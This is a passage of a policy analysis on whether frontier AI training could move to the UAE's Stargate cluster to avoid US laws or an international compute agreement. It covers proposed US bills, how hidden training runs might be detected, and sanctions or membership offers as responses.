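| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Department can limit how fast capabilities grow, or the inputs to development | Could prevent the run, with the same legal uncertainty |
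| MONITOR Act | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model | Would not stop the training, but could keep the model off the American market |
| "Kill switch" bill | The Department of Homeland Security can order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies | Seems aimed at finished models more than at training |

The best guide to whether such a law would apply abroad is the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It covers any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and does not mention where the training takes place. The bill also combines the revenue and AI spending of affiliated companies when it decides which developers face the strictest duties, so a large developer could not avoid those duties by giving the work to a small Emirati subsidiary.

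The phrase "foreign commerce" may not be enough, though. American courts presume that a law applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. In *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil Company* (1991), an American said his American employer had discriminated against him in Saudi Arabia. The Supreme Court ruled that the federal employment law did not apply there, even though its definition of commerce included trade with places outside the United States. Congress amended the law later that year to protect Americans working abroad for American companies.

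A court could still uphold an order against a run in Abu Dhabi if it decided that the important conduct took place in the United States. Managers in San Francisco would probably approve the run, and engineers there would start and monitor it. To avoid that argument, a developer would have to move its staff as well as its computation. Congress could remove most of the doubt by adding one sentence that applies the law to American developers wherever they train.

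The penalties would matter to a company that kept its business in the United States. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer that ignored an emergency order could face a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful violations would be crimes. At the price OpenAI reportedly agreed to pay Oracle, the first phase of Stargate UAE would rent for about $7 million a day, so the maximum fine would more than double the cost of using it. A rich company could afford that, but paying the fine would not protect its executives from criminal conviction.

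The orders suit an emergency better than a lasting cap on training. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, before a 66-day training run had ended, and a final order after 90 days unless the secretary made a fresh finding of imminent risk.

The SAFE AI Act comes closer to a lasting ceiling. Hashim and colleagues quote a provision that would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, require companies to stay within limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models", which include computing power. The bill would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, presents the bill as a set of federal safety requirements and does not discuss training abroad.

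Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed. If it passed in mid-2027, most of its provisions would start to apply around the end of 2028, almost a year after Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to reach a gigawatt. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI moves much faster than political institutions, and this delay is an example. But the delay also gives developers less reason to leave, because they could keep training at home in the meantime.

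Developers would find it hard to escape Amodei's own proposals of November 2026 by moving abroad. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called for government power to block risky training and for outside evaluators to be placed in the laboratories. Evaluators who saw a company's budgets and staff plans would notice a large run moving abroad long before a court had ruled on jurisdiction. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. No developer would move to the Gulf to avoid this wait, since the move would probably take longer.

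Washington could also use existing powers, without a new law. The Commerce Department has already imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model because of a vulnerability. LawAI, a legal research group, calls the legal authority for this potentially questionable and objects that Anthropic got no due process. If such controls survive in court, the department could require a license before a developer sent unreleased weights to Abu Dhabi. Controls on training code would be a further step. The July version of the FRONTIER Act might limit these powers, however, because it would allow the federal government to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through emergency orders.

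A developer could try to leave completely by moving its headquarters and registration to Abu Dhabi. Since 2004, US tax law has treated some companies that move abroad on paper as American if their old shareholders still own at least 80 percent of them, and Congress could write the same test into an AI law. Individual researchers could more easily resign and start a new company in the Gulf, but they would arrive without the weights, the code or an approved supply of chips.

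The weakest premise is therefore that the US government would let a developer move what it needed out of the country. If it had just restricted training at home, it would have little reason to let the same company export its weights to do the same training elsewhere. A loophole could still last for some months while Congress or the courts dealt with it, which is long enough for a training run if the cluster is ready.

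### Case 4: An Emirati or Chinese developer trains there

The lower the agreement's limit, the less demanding this case is. Emirati laboratories have already trained several models above the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft, and they could do it again with a tiny fraction of the country's hardware. For a run of that size, every premise holds except the UAE's wish to train outside an agreement. Even without that wish, a laboratory might go ahead because nobody had told it to stop.

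A run at the scale of Grok 4 would be much harder for the UAE. It would need most of the first phase of Stargate UAE, the consent of whoever owns the chips, and a team that could manage a run about a hundred times larger than K2-V2's. Of these, the UAE is weakest on the team's experience, though starting from a strong open model would help.

A Chinese developer would have the experience but would struggle to get the chips. According to the Federal Register notice, BIS applies its chip license requirement to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company is located. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Dubai therefore could not import GB300s without a license. It might try to rent them remotely, which American law addresses less clearly. Chinese developers have a strong interest in such arrangements. Hashim and colleagues report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen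 Huang, told Congress at hearings in early December 2026 that he had not known a company called Megaspeed was diverting Nvidia chips to China.

G42 would be taking a great risk if it rented most of a large cluster to a Chinese developer for two months. Americans would almost certainly notice, and G42 could lose its permission to buy chips, its American partners and any chance of selling shares in the United States. G42's willingness is therefore the weakest assumption in the scenario of a Chinese developer training there. G42 would have much less to lose if an agreement had already driven OpenAI away and ended chip deliveries.

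Chinese chips would avoid that problem if Huawei could spare enough of them. If China joined the agreement, though, its government could forbid the training as well as the chip sales.

### What if G42 became an American company?

The effect of a share sale on the four cases depends on how much of G42 its owners sell. Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company was considering selling some of its shares to American investors. Selling a minority stake would leave Sheikh Tahnoun in control. The effects below assume that Americans would hold most of the voting rights and that G42's headquarters would be in the United States.

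In Case 1, a forbidden run would be much less likely if G42 were an American company. Washington could order the company to shut down its machines, and its directors would have to obey or risk prosecution. Abu Dhabi would have to seize the site from a company with American owners, instead of asking an Emirati company to use its own property. Seizure would still be physically possible, because the technicians, buildings and power supply would be in the UAE.

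In Case 2 the change would make training more likely. A secure supply of chips would help G42 borrow money and finish building the gigawatt of data center capacity, and American developers would have less political trouble renting from the company.

The FRONTIER Act would have a limited effect on Case 3, because its July version regulates the developer that trains a model, and a company that only rents out machines might fall outside it. If G42 trained a frontier model itself, it could come under the bill. The bill would also create a public registry of large frontier developers and require them to disclose their real owners, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July version. Those disclosures could show whether Sheikh Tahnoun still controlled an American G42 through other companies.

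In Case 4, an American-owned G42 could refuse Emirati or Chinese developers on Washington's orders. But before an agreement took effect, Abu Dhabi could still buy chips through a ministry, whose permission does not expire. Selling G42 to Americans would therefore reduce the risk only if Washington also monitored or limited the ministries' chip purchases.

### Would other governments notice?

The size of a forbidden training run largely determines whether anyone can detect it. The table assumes a 90-day run on GB300s in 16-bit arithmetic, with the same chip utilization and cooling as before.

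| Size of run | Chips needed | Power with cooling | What it would look like from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations, Scher and colleagues' limit | 150 | 0.3 MW | Two racks in a room, using as much power as a large supermarket |
| 10^26, Belfield's threshold | 15,000 | 34 MW | An ordinary commercial data center |
| 5×10^26, Grok 4 | 73,000 | 170 MW | Most of the first phase of Stargate UAE |
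| 5×10^27, the projected record for December 2026 | 735,000 | 1,700 MW | A campus larger than Stargate UAE |

Satellites cannot detect a training run of 10^24 operations, though inspectors might find one from chip sales records, an informant or the finished model. A treaty with a limit that low has to track individual chips.

A gigawatt site is impossible to hide. Commercial satellite images show the buildings, substations and cooling equipment, from which analysts can estimate how much power the site could use. Heat indicates whether the site is running. Each of the first two buildings would release about 120 megawatts of heat. If all of that left through a six-hectare roof, it would be 2,000 watts per square meter, about twice the strength of midday sunlight. Most of it would leave as hot air, but thermal sensors on satellites should still detect a difference between a busy building and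 an idle one, especially at night.

Telling training from inference is harder. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a 2025 paper by engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes how a training site's power use swings sharply within seconds as its chips pause to exchange results. Power use at a site that serves users tends to rise and fall with their daily activity. Abu Dhabi's utility could see these patterns, but a foreign government would need access to the utility's data or sensors near the site, and an operator can smooth the swings with batteries or by giving the chips extra work. Reinforcement learning makes the two even harder to tell apart because it involves running inference during training.

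Context might be better evidence than the power signal. For example, if an agreement forced OpenAI and Oracle to leave Stargate UAE, most of the site should go idle. If the buildings were still hot weeks later and G42 had announced no large new customers, a secret training run would be one of the few plausible explanations.

Splitting a medium-sized run across several sites would help to hide it. Wood Mackenzie's estimate implies that all data centers in the UAE together drew an average of about 340 megawatts in 2025. A run at Belfield's threshold would use a tenth of that, and ten sites could each draw about three megawatts without attracting attention. A run the size of Grok 4's would use half of that total, so it would be harder to hide even across ten sites. The sites would also need dedicated fiber links carrying very heavy traffic, which a foreign intelligence service might notice.

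Underground sites would hide more than dispersed ones, but not everything. The 1,400 racks in the first phase would need only about 5,600 square meters, at four square meters each. Excavating a hall of that size, eight meters high, would produce about 45,000 cubic meters of rock, or 4,500 truckloads, plus more for the power equipment. Images would show the trucks but not the tunnel's purpose. The site would also have to get rid of about 240 megawatts of heat. Cooling fans in the mountains would be easy to find, but a coastal site could mix its heat into the warm water that a desalination plant already returns to the sea.

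Published work on verification does not treat satellites as sufficient. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) examines ten methods, including several that need little or no help from the suspected country, such as satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. The UAE is unusually exposed to whistleblowers because most of its skilled staff are foreigners who will eventually go home. Customs data would give the US government a rough count of the American chips delivered, although the Megaspeed affair shows that chips do not always stay with the first buyer.

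The more reliable methods need access to the machines. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a record of the weights they are training. Inspectors could then check a sample of chips and ask the developer to show how it produced those weights. This could catch a forbidden run inside a permitted data center, but only if the owner admits inspectors and the chips have the right software. A non-party has no duty to admit inspectors or install the software.

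Finke's four-month notice period depends on an outsider having to build a data center first. Once Stargate UAE has its chips, Abu Dhabi could repeat Grok 4's training in about two months. The parties would therefore need to monitor how existing sites are used and decide in advance what evidence would justify a response.

### What could they do about it?

In Cases 1 and 4, cutting off chip supplies would not stop a training run already under way, and locking the accounts would work only where American companies operate the machines.

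Financial sanctions could come within days, as they did against Russia in 2022. Threatening to freeze Abu Dhabi's foreign assets might work better than freezing them, which would disrupt companies that Emirati funds have invested in and anger a major oil exporter that hosts American forces. The parties would more likely begin with sanctions on G42, its executives, and the engineers and suppliers who helped with the run. Sanctions on people could affect a run before it finished, because a small team would be hard to replace.

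Pressure on the UAE would be strongest if both the United States and China were parties to the agreement. The UAE relies on the United States for its defense and trades more with China than with any other country, so it could not turn to one for support against the other. If the United States were outside the agreement, the remaining parties would have much less power. European governments could object to American companies training models in Abu Dhabi, but that would put them in a dispute with the United States as well as the UAE.

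Military force is the last resort in Scher and colleagues' draft, but it is hard to imagine an attack on a site near an air base that American forces use. Cyber sabotage would be less dangerous and easier to deny, and the developer could lose most of a training run if a few weeks of it were corrupted. Sabotage would also invite retaliation and make the UAE less willing to join later.

Offering the UAE membership is likely to work better than punishing it, if the offer comes early. At the price in Oracle's contract with OpenAI, the parties to the agreement could rent all of Stargate UAE's first phase for about $2.6 billion a year and use it for inference under inspection. This would give G42 its income and keep the chips in use. It might also encourage other countries to build clusters in the hope of a similar payment, so the parties would have to limit the offer to chips delivered before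 a fixed date.

Negotiations over membership could easily last longer than a training run, so the parties would need a temporary freeze, as in the nuclear talks with Iran. In November 2013, Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium above 5 percent for six months and to give inspectors daily access to its enrichment plants. In return, six powers eased some sanctions and released $4.2 billion of its frozen funds in installments. Under a similar deal, the UAE could stop large training runs and admit inspectors while the two sides discussed chips and permanent terms. A working cluster would give the UAE something to bargain with, as its existing stock of enriched uranium did for Iran.

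| Case | Who trains | What must hold | How visible it is | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The United States is a party and the UAE is not | G42 or an Emirati laboratory, on chips already delivered | Enough chips and staff, and a decision to defy Washington; the decision is the weakest premise | The site is plain to see; its use for training is harder to prove | Abu Dhabi; Washington, if American companies still control access |
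| 2. The United States is outside, or foreign sites are exempt | OpenAI or another American developer | Washington allows it and the developer prefers Abu Dhabi to larger sites at home; the preference is the weakest premise | High; the company might announce it | Washington, the developer, the operators and Abu Dhabi |
| 3. Only American national law restricts training | An American developer that moves its run | The law does not apply abroad and Washington lets weights and staff leave; Washington's consent is the weakest premise | High, especially with evaluators inside the company | American courts and regulators, the operators and Abu Dhabi |
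| 4. An Emirati or Chinese developer trains there | TII, MBZUAI, G42 or a Chinese company | Near the frontier, Emirati experience or G42's willingness to host a Chinese company is the weakest premise; below it, little more than a decision to proceed | Very low at 10^24 operations, high at the scale of Grok 4 | Abu Dhabi and the owner of the chips; Beijing, for a Chinese developer; Washington, if G42 is American |
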